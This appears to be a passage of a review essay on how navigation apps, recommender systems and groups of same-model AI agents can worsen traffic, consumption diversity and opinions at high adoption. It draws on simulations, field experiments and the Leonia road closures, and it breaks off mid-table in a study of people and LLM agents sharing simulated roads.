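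Toso and colleagues repeated the heavy-traffic case in Aimsun, software that simulates individual vehicles. The queue formed again at high adoption, although it levelled off instead of growing without limit, as it had in the model. Total travel time on the two routes kept falling, partly because fewer cars were getting onto them, so a developer who measured only those routes would have reported an improvement.

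The other problem is oscillation, in which drivers move back and forth between routes because they react to the same live data. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, study two congested parallel highways with a steady inflow of λ vehicles. Let r be the share of arriving drivers who choose the first highway and z the number of extra cars on the second. Then

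rate of change of z = (1 − 2r)λ

rate of change of r = r(1 − r)z

When the second highway is fuller, z is positive and r rises. By the time both highways hold the same number of cars, r is above one half, so the first highway keeps filling. r starts to fall only once the first highway is fuller, and then it falls too far. The quantity z²/2 − λ ln(r(1 − r)) stays constant, so the swings never die down, much like those of a frictionless pendulum. When the highways are not congested, the same model settles at an equilibrium.

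In the previous section, an app that used yesterday's data sent half of all drivers to a different road each day. Bianchin and Pasqualetti show that fresher data are not enough to fix this. They propose limiting how quickly drivers react, for instance by changing how often apps update their suggestions.

Toso and colleagues prove that traffic in their model always settles, so oscillation is not inevitable in theory. Their result probably differs because their app users respond immediately to current travel times, whereas in the other model the share of drivers on each road changes gradually and overshoots. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026) identifies a class of traffic information that guarantees a single stable equilibrium and keeps parallel roads free of congestion. So the same adoption share can lead to steady or unsteady traffic depending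 on how the app presents its data. A safety case would have to cover the update rule, because changing it could affect traffic even if every recommendation still looked accurate.

### Florence, Milan and Rome

The networks above are small enough to solve by hand. *Navigation Services Amplify Concentration of Traffic and Emissions in Our Cities* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulates whole cities with routes from commercial services. The simulations run in SUMO, an open-source program that moves each vehicle through a digital road map and models queues, traffic lights and slowdowns. The start and end points of trips come from the GPS records of private cars, which cover between 2% and 5% of registered vehicles.

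The routes come from six services: Google Maps, Bing Maps, MapBox, and TomTom's fastest, shortest and eco-friendly options. For each service and city, the researchers raise the share of drivers using the service from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They run each setting ten times with a different random choice of users. The other drivers also aim for a fast route, but the program distorts their estimates by multiplying the expected time on each road by a random factor between 1 and 5.

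Route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one vehicle uses, rises by about 1% at most as adoption begins to grow. It falls below its starting level somewhere between 25% and 50% adoption, and at full adoption it is up to 14% lower. This happens because a service tends to give the same route to everyone who asks for the same trip.

The other main outcome is carbon dioxide (CO2) per vehicle, which in these simulations rises and falls almost together with fuel use, other pollutants and noise. The table shows the results for heavy traffic, relative to a city where nobody uses the service.

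| City | Fall in route diversity at full adoption | CO2 in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% | Savings peak at about 27%, at 70–80% adoption, then shrink |
| Milan | 3.8–6.9% | With Google Maps and TomTom, savings reach 19–22% at full adoption; with MapBox and Bing, they peak at about 12%, at 60–70% adoption |
| Rome | 9.7–14.3% | Savings peak at 3.3% on average, at 20–70% adoption depending on the service; with four services, emissions later exceed the starting level |

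The reversal is clearest in Rome, where Bing's routes work best at 20% adoption but raise emissions by 9.1% at high adoption. The corresponding increases are 4.6% for MapBox, 2.2% for Google Maps and 0.5% for TomTom's fastest routes. A trial in Rome with one driver in ten would have shown none of these increases. No trial of Google Maps in Milan would have revealed Rome's problem, whatever the adoption share.

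The results are better in light traffic, where full adoption reduces emissions by 2–5% in Florence and 7–11% in Milan. Rome is again the exception, with increases of 1–2.4% for Google Maps, Bing and TomTom's fastest routes.

As with the others, the savings from TomTom's eco-friendly option level off as more drivers use it. In Rome they peak at 70% adoption, a higher rate than for the others. A route that is cleanest for one car may no longer be cleanest when thousands of cars take it.

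To find out whether the shape of these three cities was responsible, Cornacchia and colleagues also simulated an artificial grid of streets. When all the cars had the same origin and destination, route diversity and emissions both kept falling as adoption rose. When they added a second stream of traffic that crossed the first, the emissions savings levelled off, as they had in the real cities. Using fewer roads therefore seems to be harmful only when the popular routes cross, because each stream then delays the other.

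Competition between services is unlikely to help much. Routes from different services overlap by 70% to 97% on average, and the results were similar when drivers used a mixture of them. As with the five apps that all recommended road B, the effect depends on the services' combined adoption share, which no single developer can observe directly.

These results come from simulations, and the size of the savings depends on how badly drivers without an app choose their routes. The random factor that represents their mistakes also spreads them over more roads. However, the overall pattern was the same with smaller and larger errors. The demand data for Florence are thin, with 5,477 trips by 1,184 vehicles after filtering, compared with 113,323 trips in Milan.

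A more serious limit is that the services had no data on the simulated jams, so they supplied routes for typical traffic at a given hour. A live service might send later drivers around a jam, which would reduce the concentration, but it might also cause the oscillations described above. Cornacchia and colleagues expect the feedback between drivers and services to strengthen the effect, but their simulations do not test this.

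Drivers without the service share the roads with those who have it. This interference distorts any comparison between the two groups within the same run. Comparing a whole run at 0% adoption with one at 100% avoids the problem, because each run is a separate city. Within the simulation, that comparison gives the effect of full adoption, which a pilot on real roads cannot measure.

### How much navigation helps

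The same three-city results are also good evidence in favour of navigation apps. In Milan, the best-known services cut peak-hour emissions by about a fifth even when every driver follows them. In Florence, the saving is large at the best adoption share and smaller at full adoption. Rome is the only one of the three cities where heavy use of some services leaves the city worse off than not having them.

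*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) simulates Salt Lake City with and without Google Maps routing for a subset of vehicles, using a model calibrated with Google Maps location data and state traffic data. The routed drivers saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their emissions. The real benefit may be larger, because the simulation left out route changes during the trip, which the researchers expect to matter most in heavy congestion. But the figures don't measure whether other people's trips became longer, and they cover only one level of use.

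In Bianchin and Pasqualetti's model, an equilibrium exists whenever incoming traffic is below the maximum the network can carry, so app routing need not waste capacity. Developers also don't have to give every user their fastest route. In *Navigation services and urban sustainability*, Nanni and Pappalardo (2023) find in simulations that adding randomness to the suggestions may lower emissions, and Google has tested spreading traffic on real roads in ten US cities.

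Differences in adoption and traffic levels probably explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies, as Cornacchia and colleagues suggest. Studies of light traffic or a modest number of users tend to find savings, while studies of crowded networks with near-universal use may find none. Both findings can be correct for the conditions studied. For most cities, the evidence favours having navigation apps over having none, but it doesn't support assuming that the savings from a small trial will grow in proportion to the number of users. City-wide averages also don't show which streets receive the extra traffic.

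### Leonia, New Jersey

Leonia is a borough of about 9,200 people, a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York. Drivers had used it as a shortcut for decades, but by 2018 navigation apps were regularly routing thousands of cars a day through it, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). The police chief, Thomas Rowe, said more than 2,000 vehicles often came through from just one of three highway exits, KSL's *Town beset by traffic via navigation apps closes off streets* reported.

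Much of the harm fell on people who were not using the apps. Residents had trouble getting out of their driveways. Rowe told CBS New York, in *Leonia Set To Close Local Roads To Drivers*, that traffic could come to a standstill from one border of the town to the other. Leonia had 18 police officers, and Rowe said they could not reach calls quickly enough. He added that the town was on the way to three hospitals.

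On 22 January 2018 the borough closed most of its streets, 60 side streets in all, to non-residents during the morning and evening rush hours. McCowan (2018) reported in *New Jersey town closes streets to non-residents during rush hour* that residents received yellow tags for their cars. Other drivers faced a $200 fine. State-owned roads stayed open, according to SSTI's *When Waze clogs the streets, can communities close them to outsiders?* (2018), and people with business in the town could still come in.

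Within a month of the ban, local businesses complained that they were losing customers, and the borough promised clearer signs, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018). BTPM (2018) reported that by May the borough faced several lawsuits and New Jersey's attorney general had called the ban "legally invalid". The police had not issued any citations. Mayor Judah Zeigler said that the aim had never been to raise money and that the town had been working with Waze and Google Maps for some time.

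It is uncertain how much of the traffic was an induced shift, because the bridge was a bottleneck and Leonia a shortcut long before the apps existed. The reports give no traffic counts that separate the apps' contribution from general growth. Whatever the apps contributed, a developer's data would count a driver who saved ten minutes by cutting through Leonia as a success, without recording the delay to residents stuck in their driveways.

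## Recommender systems that learn from choices they influenced

Leonia's streets emptied after every rush hour. The effects of a recommender system, which selects and ranks films, songs, products or posts for each user, can last longer because people's choices become the data for later versions. Recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix, which totalled nearly 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026). A service like this learns mostly from behaviour it has influenced.

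### The retraining loop

The loop has five steps:

1. Ranking: the system scores the available items for each user and sorts them.
2. Exposure: the user sees the top of the list, perhaps 20 items out of thousands.
3. Choice: the user picks one of these items, finds something else without help, or leaves.
4. Logging: the service records the choice.
5. Retraining: the developer fits the next version to the log, and that version produces the next ranking.

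Suppose a streaming service has two films, A and B, and 1,000 visitors a day (all numbers invented). It puts A at the top of the page for 900 visitors and B for the other 100. Visitors either watch the film at the top or leave. Of those who see A, 40% watch it, and of those who see B, 50% do. The day's log contains 360 plays of A and 50 of B. If the developer retrains the system to favour whatever people play most, it will show A to even more visitors, although B is the more appealing film. The next log will contain fewer plays of B, which will seem to confirm the decision, and the system may stop changing while it still favours the less appealing film.

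This loop can change what people see and consume, what they come to prefer, and what producers make. In the example, A gains viewers even though nobody's taste has changed. People who keep seeing A may then start to like that kind of film. If studios then make more such films, even visitors who ignore the recommendations choose from a different selection.

The evidence is strongest for what people see and consume, because platforms record both and can run randomised experiments on millions of users. The evidence on preferences comes from a few experiments lasting between a few minutes and a few weeks, with mixed results. What producers make is the least studied.

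### Testing on logged data

Before releasing a new version, developers usually test it offline. They hide part of the log and count how often the new version gives a high rank to the items people chose. In the example, a version that always puts A at the top would match 360 of the 410 plays, or 88%, and one that always puts B at the top would match 12%. Yet if each were released to all 1,000 visitors, the first would lead to 400 plays a day and the second to 500. The worse version scores higher in the offline test because the old system rarely put B at the top.

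Tests that use logged choices are biased towards systems similar to the one that produced the log, as Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt explain in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). One of their examples is MovieLens, a research website that recommends films by collaborative filtering, which infers a person's taste from the past choices of many users. Many researchers test their systems on its public datasets. Other collaborative filtering systems will therefore probably do well in these tests, whether or not they would serve people better.

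Developers can partly correct the bias by weighting each film's plays, dividing them by the probability that the old system showed the film. This gives 360/0.9 = 400 for A and 50/0.1 = 500 for B, which is the correct order. The method requires a record of those probabilities, and it fails for any item that the old system never showed. Estimates are also noisy for rarely shown items such as B, which had only 50 plays. Even a perfect correction estimates only how people would respond now, which may differ from what they would choose after a year of seeing B every day.

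The problem grows as a larger share of choices follows the recommendations, because the log then contains fewer choices that the system did not influence. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

### The diversity paradox

Chaney and colleagues also simulated many rounds of this loop in communities of 100 users with fixed preferences, with new items arriving over time. When they trained a recommender only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, but the effect soon faded. When they retrained it at every step, the choices kept converging beyond what perfect recommendations would have produced, with no corresponding gain in benefit to users. Users who benefited less generally converged more.

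*T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a general simulation tool, reproduced this pattern with 400 trials for each recommender. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, but the replication used the same assumptions about how people choose.

People's consumption can become more alike even while each person's becomes more varied. Suppose four people each listen to a different podcast, A, B, C or D, and a recommender then leads all of them to switch to both A and B. Each person now listens to two podcasts instead of one, but nobody listens to C or D. Researchers call this combination of rising individual diversity and falling collective diversity the diversity paradox.

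*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found that, in simulated Amazon purchases, most recommenders made individual purchases more diverse but collective purchases less diverse. After two years, the inequality of the average person's purchases was 11% to 35% lower with full adoption than with none, depending on the recommender, meaning that individuals bought a more even mix. Collective diversity was lower for most recommenders, by up to 28%. The average overlap between two people's purchases rose by 110% with the recommender LightGCN, which recommended only the 20 most popular items, but fell by 33% with another, NeuMF.

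### The 2026 revision

The same group reconsidered this result four months later in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). The paper used purchases of 1,448 items by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records for 9,254 artists from 366 users of the music site Last.fm.

They trained and tuned eight recommenders on the first six months of data, then simulated the next two years day by day. Each simulated person made as many choices per day as the real person had. For each choice, the person picked from the recommender's list of 20 items with probability η (eta), called the adoption share, and otherwise chose independently. The researchers set η to 0, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100%. They retrained the recommender every month on the choices it had helped produce, and ran each combination five times.

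Their measure of diversity is the Gini coefficient, which is higher when consumption is less diverse. It is 0 if a person has consumed each of their items equally often, and close to 1 if a single item accounts for almost all of their consumption. The collective version applies the same formula to everyone's total consumption of each item.

| Outcome | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity after two years, as adoption rises | Small changes; clearly higher with some recommenders | Much higher with all recommenders |
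| Individual diversity over time, at fixed adoption | Falls almost steadily | Falls, quickly at first |
| Collective diversity after two years, as adoption rises | Generally lower | Small changes, often lowest at intermediate adoption |
| Collective diversity over time, at fixed adoption | Falls, then levels off | Falls, then levels off |
| Overlap between people after two years, full adoption against none | More than doubles with three recommenders | Rises by at most about 15% |

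SpectralCF on Amazon increased concentration the most, raising the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 without adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In a sample of items, coffee sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%, while all the other items sold less. Electrical outlets had the largest drop, at 86%.

Of the eight recommenders, SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR concentrated Amazon purchases most sharply. They also had the lowest item coverage in the accuracy tests before the simulation, at under 8% of the catalogue, while the other five covered 39% or more. Accuracy was a poor guide to concentration, since BPR was the third most accurate of the eight. Eight recommenders on one dataset can't establish that low coverage predicts concentration, but coverage is easy to check before release.

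On Last.fm, individual diversity rose under SpectralCF mostly because listeners spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew, rather than because they discovered new music.

### Why the two readings differ

Comparing adoption shares at the end of the simulation suggests that recommendations make individuals' consumption more varied, but at any one adoption share, consumption becomes less varied over time. Both would be true if, for example, the average individual Gini coefficient (higher means less varied) rose over two years from 0.50 to 0.70 when nobody followed the recommendations and from 0.35 to 0.55 when everyone did. Consumption would end up more varied with the recommender than without it, even though the coefficient had risen by 0.20 in both cases.

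Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent increase in individual diversity "illusory" and attribute the decline over time to the feedback loop. That goes further than their results support. Diversity fell at every adoption share, including zero, where nobody used the recommendations, so the decline is not in itself an effect of adoption.

Part of it probably comes from how the simulation represents independent choices. When people choose without the recommender, 40% of their options are items they have bought before, 40% are currently popular items, and 20% are items new to them. The simulation updates these options every month, so past purchases influence later ones even without a recommender. An item's appeal within this set depends only on its popularity and random noise. Simulated people have no lasting tastes apart from their purchase history.

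The measure may also contribute, because it appears to use each person's whole history. Someone who has bought ten products once each has a Gini coefficient of 0. If one of those products is coffee and they buy it nine more times, the coefficient rises to 0.43, although their taste may not have changed. The coefficient also ignores everything a person has never bought, so someone who buys only two products, equally often, counts as perfectly diverse.

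Despite these problems, a one-off evaluation is still not enough. Suppose a safety case for the invented recommender sets a limit of 0.50 on the average individual coefficient. In a single test soon after release at full adoption, the coefficient would be 0.35 and the recommender would pass. Two years later the coefficient would be 0.55, above the limit, although adoption had not changed. A developer who tracked only the system's own users would see this rise and might blame the recommender, even though the coefficient would have been 0.70 without it. To avoid both mistakes, the developer needs repeated measurements with and without adoption on the same dates.

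### Field experiments on consumption

In an experiment at Netflix, improvements to the recommender made viewing less concentrated. From February to April 2025, Aridor and colleagues compared two groups within a sample of 8.5 million subscribers. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement that Netflix released over 60 days. The improvements increased total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. Viewing of the least popular titles hardly changed.

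They propose that a recommender defaults to recommending hits when it has too little data on who would like a less popular title. A better algorithm needs less data to find the right viewers. Moderately popular titles gain most because they have enough data for the improvement to matter and a large enough potential audience. Niche titles still have too little data and too few potential viewers.

This experiment compares a good recommender with a slightly better one, so it doesn't show what would happen without recommendations. All six researchers worked at Netflix, so they could run an experiment that outsiders could not, but they also had an interest in the result. Another Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), uses a model of viewing to estimate that replacing the current system with recommendations by popularity would reduce engagement by 12%, and replacing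 it with matrix factorisation, an older form of collaborative filtering, would reduce it by 4%. Both changes would make consumption much less diverse.

Several of the simulated recommenders, including BPR, use matrix factorisation. The simulations may therefore overstate how much a modern commercial recommender concentrates consumption, and evidence about diversity from one algorithm may not apply to its replacement.

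Personalisation on Spotify produced the reverse of the diversity paradox. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, some received personalised suggestions and others received the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%. It also raised collective diversity by 6%, but lowered individual diversity by 11.5% among people who streamed at least one podcast.

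The individual figure does not isolate the effect of personalisation, because personalisation persuaded more people to try podcasts, so the listeners in the two groups were different kinds of people. Spotify also did not update the recommendations during the test, so the experiment covers exposure and choice but not retraining.

Holtz and colleagues contrast their result with a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in which a recommender reduced collective diversity but left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher. They attribute the disagreement to differences in algorithms, settings and measures. The experiments leave little doubt that recommendations change what people consume, but the effect on diversity depends on the algorithm and on what it replaces.

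### Filter bubbles and changing preferences

A person may watch more of something because it is easier to find, without liking it more, so researchers have to measure something other than consumption to detect a change in preferences. Most of the relevant experiments measure political attitudes, partly because of concern about filter bubbles, in which a feed mainly shows people content similar to what they have already viewed.

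Researchers disagree about how often filter bubbles occur. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one audit of YouTube that used 100,000 automated accounts and found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning accounts. Another examined 800 political channels and found that the algorithm favoured mainstream and politically neutral content. Audits that use automated accounts can show what YouTube recommends, but not whether its recommendations change people's opinions.

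Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on people in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 participants for four experiments. In three of these, participants chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some participants saw two recommendations from each side, while others saw three that agreed with the video and one that opposed it.

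The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had almost no consistent effect on their attitudes. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They could also detect persuasion, since the researchers' choice of the first video did influence moderates. But sessions lasted only 23 minutes on average. If one session a week shifted someone's attitude by 0.002, the experiments would miss it, but the shifts would total about 0.1 after a year if they added up. The shifts might instead fade between sessions, and Liu and colleagues say that their design does not address long-term exposure.

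Two experiments on the social network X did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day trial with 1,256 participants that changed how often people saw posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. One group saw 91% fewer such posts than its control group, and another saw 23% more. These changes altered affective polarization, meaning how people feel about their own party and the opposing one.

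Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a longer experiment in the summer of 2023, randomly assigning 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted users' opinions in a conservative direction. Users who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, for example, and an index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Party allegiance and affective polarization did not change detectably.

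Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and people kept following these accounts after it was switched off. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The same mechanism may explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one.

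People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. If the explanation is right, though, a developer can't test for this kind of harm by turning off the recommender for existing users and looking for a change. Restoring an old version might not undo the effect either, because users would still follow the same accounts.

None of these designs covers both the full loop and real changes in preferences over several years.

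| Evidence | Time covered | What it cannot show about slow change |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations of the loop | Up to two years | How real people's tastes develop, because the researchers decide how simulated people behave |
| Spotify experiment | Two weeks | The effect of retraining on listeners' new choices |
| Netflix experiment | 60 days | Habits that take longer to form |
| YouTube-like website | 23 minutes on average | Effects that build up over repeated sessions |
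| Reranked X feeds | Ten days | Whether the effect lasts, because the final survey came a day later |
| Algorithm on or off on X | Seven weeks | The effect of years of use, or of changing the feed for everyone |

Like the traffic pilot, the experiments on X involved only a few thousand people, so they did not change what millions of others post, share or follow. Randomised groups on the same platform may also affect each other through shared training data.

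### What producers make

Creators can respond to a recommender by making more of what it promotes. *T-RECS* includes a simulation of this in which each creator starts with a wide range of content and then moves towards whatever users chose most recently. Every creator's range narrowed over time, and it narrowed more when the recommender relied on popularity or on users' social connections.

The range also narrowed when the recommendations were random, so much of the effect comes from the assumption that creators follow feedback. As with the Amazon simulation, the algorithm's influence can be measured only by comparing recommenders. The measure covers one creator at a time, and the whole catalogue can remain diverse if creators specialise in different things. *T-RECS* does not treat specialisation as harmful in itself.

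Evidence from real markets is indirect. Aridor and colleagues find that better recommendations help moderately popular titles, and they cite Benner and Waldfogel (2023), who document sustained production of medium-budget films. That pattern is consistent with the finding, but it doesn't separate the effect of recommendations from other effects of streaming.

An experiment that divides a platform's users into two groups can't answer this question well, because both groups choose from the same catalogue. If Netflix commissioned a film because its new algorithm had found an audience for it, subscribers still on the old algorithm could watch the film too. And few films commissioned during a 60-day experiment would be finished before it ended.

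## Groups of AI agents that run on the same model

People respond differently to the same recommendation. For example, some drivers ignore a suggested detour, and some viewers have already seen a recommended film. AI agents that choose routes, products or trades for their users may vary much less, because thousands of them can run on one model and tend to respond to the same information in the same way.

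When many decision makers rely on one algorithm, computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture. The analogy is with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field grows the same variety. The obvious danger is correlated errors, which decision makers make together and which therefore do not cancel out. But *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can also do harm when it works as intended.

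### A better tool with worse results

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose there are three candidates (all numbers invented). One is worth £10,000 a year more than their wages, one exactly their wages, and one £10,000 less. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a factor of 2 for the human evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm. The table shows a firm's average gain from its hire.

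| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | £2,415 | £2,305 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | £2,721 | £2,330 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then gains £2,330 on average, less than the £2,415 it would have gained if both had used their own evaluators. The average gain for the firm that hires first rises from £4,286 to £4,661. But the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice, which is worth £0 on average, whereas an independent ranking would have brought it £544.

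Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for this type of ranking, there is always an algorithm that has this effect, whatever the candidates are worth and however accurate the human evaluators are. They compare the effect to Braess's paradox. The loss is 3.5% in the example above, about 4% in a similar example of theirs, and only about 0.2% in another of theirs with three firms. Such losses may be hard to notice because nothing visibly fails.

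*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that firms choosing freely among any number of shared and private rankings achieve at least half of the best possible total value. This limits the loss to one half, but few safety cases could accept a loss that large. The proof also assumes that no candidate has a negative value, which excludes the example above, and that each ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

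Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the problem. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that the models of harm assume people make errors independently, although people share many biases. It adds that a shared algorithm could combine many separate assessments. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms made the best hires when they shared one algorithm that averaged all their estimates. They did slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worst when they shared an ordinary algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether firms could build the averaging algorithm in practice.

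Combining assessments solves a shortage of information, but it would not prevent congestion if every agent still picked the same road.

### When copies need to disagree

Copies of a model could avoid this problem if they were good at choosing differently from one another. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in 16 language models and a group of people. Subjects answered open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching another subject's answer, and others were rewarded for giving a different one.

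When rewarded for giving the same answer, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time and two people agreed 31% of the time. When rewarded for giving different answers, people agreed only 4% of the time. The copies also responded to this incentive, but they still agreed 27% of the time, even though their written reasoning often included a sensible strategy, such as choosing something obscure.

Agreement fell when the researchers paired different models, gave the models different personas, or asked them to list many answers and pick one at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, also reduced agreement. But even at extreme temperatures, the models were worse than people at differing. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy had little effect.

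### One added sentence

Takahiro Ezaki and two colleagues at the University of Tokyo studied a situation in which such agreement makes trips longer. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 50 agents commuted on two identical roads for 60 simulated days. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road, as in the earlier invented example. Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning. Each day, it saw a message along with its own road and travel time for the past five days, and the prompt asked it to consider how other drivers might react.

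The researchers compared four messages, with ten runs of each. The first said there was no traffic report. The second gave yesterday's travel times on both roads. The third was a tip that named the less crowded road. The fourth added a warning to the tip that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch, which might congest that road.

| Message | Share taking yesterday's quieter road | Mean trip (minutes) | Loss from average bias | Loss from variation |
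|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96% | 96 | 34 | 0.1 |
| Travel times | 69% | 71 | 6 | 5 |
| Tip | 54% | 64 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Tip and warning | 4% | 95 | 34 | 0.2 |

(Trip times are medians over the ten runs and the other columns are averages, so the rows do not add up exactly.)

With no report, almost all the agents switched roads every day, and the jam moved with them. With the tip alone, traffic stayed fairly balanced. After the researchers added the warning, about 96% of the agents crowded onto one road and stayed there, although an agent that switched alone would typically have saved 69 minutes. The researchers continued all ten of these runs to day 100, and the jam never cleared.

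The warning of a rush to the quieter road was a self-defeating forecast, because it led the agents to avoid that road. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These reasons may not reflect how the model reached its decisions, but they fit this explanation.

### Bias and variation

The last two columns of the table come from a formula. If a share p of drivers takes one road and 1 − p takes the other, the mean trip is

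p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

Let f be the share of drivers who take the road that was less crowded the day before. On any day f equals either p or 1 − p, and both give the same squared term. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so over many days

mean trip = 60 + 160[(f̄ − ½)² + Var(f)]

where f̄ is the average of f and Var(f) is its variance from day to day. (Days that follow an exact tie don't count, since neither road was less crowded.)

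The first term is the delay caused by a lasting bias. If 4% of drivers take the quieter road every day, the mean trip is 60 + 160 × 0.46², or about 94 minutes. The second term is the delay caused by variation. If f alternates between 20% and 80%, the average is 50%, but the variance is 0.09 and the mean trip is still 74 minutes.

Without a report, the agents were biased towards the road that had been quieter the day before, and with the warning they were biased away from it. Both biases added about the same amount of travel time, so a developer who recorded only travel times could not have told which one the agents had.

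Adding yesterday's travel times to the message shortened the mean trip from 95 to 86 minutes when agents received the warning, but lengthened it from 64 to 80 minutes when they received the plain tip. With the tip, the travel times gave each agent more accurate information, but they also raised the share who took the quieter road from 54% to 82%, and congestion alternated between the two roads.

### Warning only some of the agents

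With the travel times alone, too many agents chose the quieter road, and with the warning, too few did. The researchers therefore gave the warning to some agents and the travel times to the rest. If a share x receives the warning and both groups keep their usual habits, traffic balances when

0.695(1 − x) + 0.038x = 0.5

which gives x = 0.30. In groups of 20, the mean trip took 71 minutes when nobody received the warning, 65 minutes when five agents did, 69 with ten, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty. In groups of 50, the best result was 63.5 minutes, with 12 agents warned.

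Sending the warning to about 30% of the agents worked best, but it was hardly better than sending the plain tip to everyone, which gave 64 minutes. The best share also depends on how this model responds, on average, to the two messages, so a developer who relied on it would have to find it again after every model update.

Correcting a harmful message can itself cause a jam. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the warning with travel times on day 31. At least 96% of the agents then chose the quieter road on the same day, and the mean trip time was 94 to 100 minutes. It fell to between 67 and 74 minutes over days 36 to 50.

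### Other models

The size of the effect varied widely between models. The table shows mean trip times over five runs, so the first row differs slightly from the figures above.

| Model | Tip (minutes) | Tip and warning (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 |
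| GPT-6 Luna, default reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 |

The Claude and Gemini agents mostly avoided the quieter road even without the warning. The warning strengthened this bias but also made their behaviour steadier from day to day. These two effects partly cancelled, so the average trip became only three to five minutes longer. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 mini much less sensitive to the warning.

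With GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, reasoning had the opposite effect. At its default setting, the plain tip alone caused a lasting jam. A developer who tested the tip on GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning would have measured a mean trip of 65 minutes. Switching to the newer model at its default setting would have raised the mean to 92 minutes, with the same message and number of users.

Each of these populations ran on a single model. The researchers did not test whether mixing models from different developers would prevent the jam, but the results of Ballestero and colleagues suggest it would help somewhat.

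### People in the same game

The researchers also recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20 for 40 rounds. Half the groups saw the travel times, and the other half saw the tip with the warning. The mean trip took 62 minutes in both cases, the same as if everyone had flipped a coin. GPT agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

Each person's bonus depended only on their own travel time, so they were not trying to balance the roads. But some nearly always followed the tip, others nearly always avoided it, and on average they took the quieter road 51% of the time. Correlation between copies of a model therefore doesn't necessarily extend to people who read the same message and decide for themselves. The comparison is imperfect because the agents were instructed to consider other drivers' reactions and the people were not.

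Another 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents, and everyone received the tip with the warning. The table shows the mean trip time in minutes.

| Agents in a group of 20 | Whole group | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
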